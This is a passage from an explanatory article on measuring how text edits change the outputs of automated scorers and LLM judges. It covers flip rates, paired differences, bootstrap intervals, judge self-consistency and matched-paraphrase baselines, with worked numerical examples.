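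The flip rate on the 750 valid edits could be anything from 0% to 24%. At one extreme, all 180 changes came from invalid edits, and at the other, all of them came from valid ones (180/750 = 24%). In general, with F flips, I invalid edits and V valid ones, the limits are

lowest rate = max(0, F − I) / V

highest rate = min(F, V) / V

To find the true figure, the tester has to count the flips among the valid edits. Suppose there are 60:

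| | Label changed | Label unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid edits | 60 | 690 | 750 |
| Invalid edits | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| All edits | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The flip rate on valid edits is 60/750, or 8%. If the unedited versions of those 750 texts also change label 4% of the time, the synonyms account for about 4 points. Subtracting the 4% of random changes from the original 18% would give 14 points, which is too high because the 18% includes edits with bad synonyms, which changed the label 48% of the time in this example.

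The tester can read less by checking all 180 texts that flipped but only a random 200 of the 820 that didn't. If 168 of those 200 edits are valid, about 689 of the 820 should be. Adding the 60 valid flips gives roughly 749 valid edits and the same rate of 8%. Checking only the flipped texts would not be enough, because the rate also depends on how many edits were valid among the texts that didn't flip.

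### Measuring the change

The basic measurement is the paired difference, which compares each edited text with its own original:

dᵢ = f(r′ᵢ) − f(rᵢ)

Comparing the edited text with a human grade, as *Judge Reliability Harness* did with its essays, answers a different question.

There are three common ways to summarise the paired differences over n texts:

mean signed change = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

mean absolute change = (1/n) Σ |dᵢ|

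flip rate = (number of texts whose label or rounded score changed) / n

Suppose five essays change by +2, −2, +1, −1 and 0 points. The mean signed change is 0, the mean absolute change is 1.2 points and the flip rate is 80%. A report that gave only the mean signed change would suggest that the edits had no effect.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool that makes 68 kinds of small edit, and gives an example from a multiple-choice science test. One edit replaced words with ones they are often confused with, such as "their" with "there". Each model's accuracy stayed almost the same even though around fifty of its answers changed, because the edit made some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong.

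In other cases the changes mostly go one way. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had four judges decide whether 3,822 answers blamed one of two people for something or neither, then added typing errors and other noise to the answers. At realistic noise levels, changes from "neither" to one of the people outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1. Such changes would make a collection of messy texts seem more biased than it was, but a flip rate alone would not distinguish them from changes that cancelled out.

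Random rises and falls in scores tend to cancel out in the mean signed change, but they add to the mean absolute change and the flip rate. Those two measures are therefore above zero even when the edit itself has no effect, so they need to be compared with the variation across repeated scores of the unedited text. Ryu and colleagues avoided this problem for three of their judges by turning off random sampling.

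All these figures need an interval showing how much they might differ with other texts. In the invented example, suppose that 45 of the 750 validly edited texts changed label only after the edit, 15 only when the classifier labelled the original again, and 15 both times. The difference is (45 − 15)/750, or 4 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 6. With 75 texts and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −2 to 10, so the tester couldn't rule out that synonyms had no effect.

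If the tester makes ten edits of each text with different random seeds, the ten results are not independent. A hundred texts with ten edits each provide less evidence than a thousand texts. The usual way to account for this is to draw texts at random with replacement, keeping all the edits of each text together, then recalculate the result and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated results gives the 95% confidence interval. The tester should also compare the averages for each seed, because one unlucky set of synonyms can make a scorer look worse than it is.

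### Using a judge to check the edits

Human readers are expensive, so Tran used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to check whether each edited text still meant the same as the original. Passing this check means little if the edit hardly changed the text, so the study also reports edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to their length.

According to the judge, edits to layout and spacing always kept the meaning, while word-level edits, such as typing errors, dropped words and WordNet synonyms chosen by sense, kept it 74% of the time. To check the judge, the study included edits meant to change the content, such as hidden instructions, and the judge rated only 15% of these as having the same meaning.

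Combining the judge with edit distance is sensible, but edit distance can't correct the judge's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question. The study also used only six source texts and gave no separate figure for synonyms, so the 74% is a poor guide to how often synonym substitution preserves meaning. Other testers could use the same method to find suspicious edits, then ask people to check a sample of both accepted and rejected edits.

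### Separating wording from noise

*JudgeSense* shows how to measure a scorer's randomness and its sensitivity to wording together. It tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received two differently worded versions of the same instruction, and also received one version twice. The measure is

ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical runs

A negative result means the judge was less consistent when the wording changed than when nothing changed. A tester could apply the same calculation to edited texts.

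The average loss was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and 5.7 points when they decided whether statements were true. Part of the difference comes from the rating scale, since five possible answers leave more room for small changes than two. When the study reduced the coherence ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. Flip rates from tests with different numbers of labels are therefore not directly comparable.

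A serious weakness of the subtraction is that it can make a very inconsistent judge appear insensitive to wording. On coherence, Llama 3 8B's judgments matched every time on identical prompts and 66.8% of the time on reworded ones, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's judgments matched only 67.0% of the time on identical prompts and 61.6% on reworded ones, a loss of 5.4 points. DeepSeek was less consistent in both conditions, but its ΔJSS looks much better.

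The reason is mathematical. Suppose a judge gives label k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. For a single text, the expected value of the measure is

ΔJSS = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

If rewording makes a perfectly consistent judge switch from "pass" to "fail", the loss on that text is 100 points. If it lowers a noisy judge's chance of "pass" from 70% to 50%, the loss is only 4 points, even though that 20-point drop could matter a great deal to a student. The study therefore doesn't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. A tester who has to use such a judge could run each version many times and compare the pass rates.

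The noise also has to be measured in the same set-up as the test. When the study ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, the judge's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. This inconsistency alone reduced the apparent effect of wording from 20.6 points to 12.4.

### Every edit changes several things

Scoring the original twice shows how much the score varies when nothing changes, but not how much it would vary after any edit of the same size. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison with such edits is essential, because nobody can change only one property of a text. Replacing "recommended" with "commended" changes the meaning slightly, but also the formality, the frequency of the word and how the model splits it into pieces. The paper borrows the term "compound treatment" from epidemiology, where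 Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele use it for an intervention that bundles several changes.

In their main example, which uses medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 cases. It changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. Because the two rates are so close, the experiment gives no good reason to think that gender mattered more than any other change in the text, and the 14.9% rate does not by itself show bias.

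A larger comparison edit can change more of a model's decisions. In a test on 100 medical cases, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of a model's decisions about whether patients could look after themselves at home, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore match the amount of text changed in each case as closely as they can.

One study shows that a noise baseline is not enough. It compared edits to the patient's gender or writing style with random variation in the model's answers, and 14 of 24 comparisons showed a clear effect. Only 2 of those 14 effects remained when it compared the edits with matched paraphrases. However, some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning, which would make the second comparison too strict, and with 100 cases the study could easily have missed small effects.

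The most useful comparison for a synonym test is usually an edit of the same size that changes the meaning. If valid synonyms change 8% of the labels and antonyms in the same positions change 60%, the scorer clearly distinguishes synonyms from antonyms. If antonyms also change only 8%, the scorer seems to be responding to the substitution itself rather than to the new word's meaning. A shuffle test can similarly compare shuffled sentences with a harmless rewrite, as Liu and colleagues did for measures of coherence.

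Yang and colleagues also recommend checking the model's probabilities as well as its labels, as Wang and colleagues did with essay grades. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B decided whether short biographies belonged to professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did, but the probabilities moved consistently towards "nurse" when the person became a woman. The shift was small compared with the usual differences between biographies, so it seldom changed the answer, but it was much too regular to be chance.

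### Reading the two results together

The table shows what each combination of results supports, assuming people have checked the edits and the tester has allowed for random variation. Chen and colleagues call a judge with the first combination "valid", but that label depends on which edits the test includes. As they point out, a wider range of harmless edits can only reveal more failures.

| After valid edits | After changes of meaning | What the results support |
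|---|---|---|
| Score stays the same | Score changes in the right direction | The scorer follows the kinds of meaning that the edits changed, at least in similar texts. It may still miss other kinds, such as swapped roles if the test used only antonyms. |
| Score stays the same | Score stays the same | The scorer is overstable. It may be counting words, giving nearly every text the same score, or using a scale too coarse to show the difference. |
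| Score changes | Score changes | The scorer is oversensitive. It may also follow meaning, but only if changes of meaning affect the score more often, more strongly or more consistently in the right direction than valid edits do. |
| Score changes | Score stays the same | The score depends on surface form and misses the meaning that the test changed, so it is a poor measure of the construct. |
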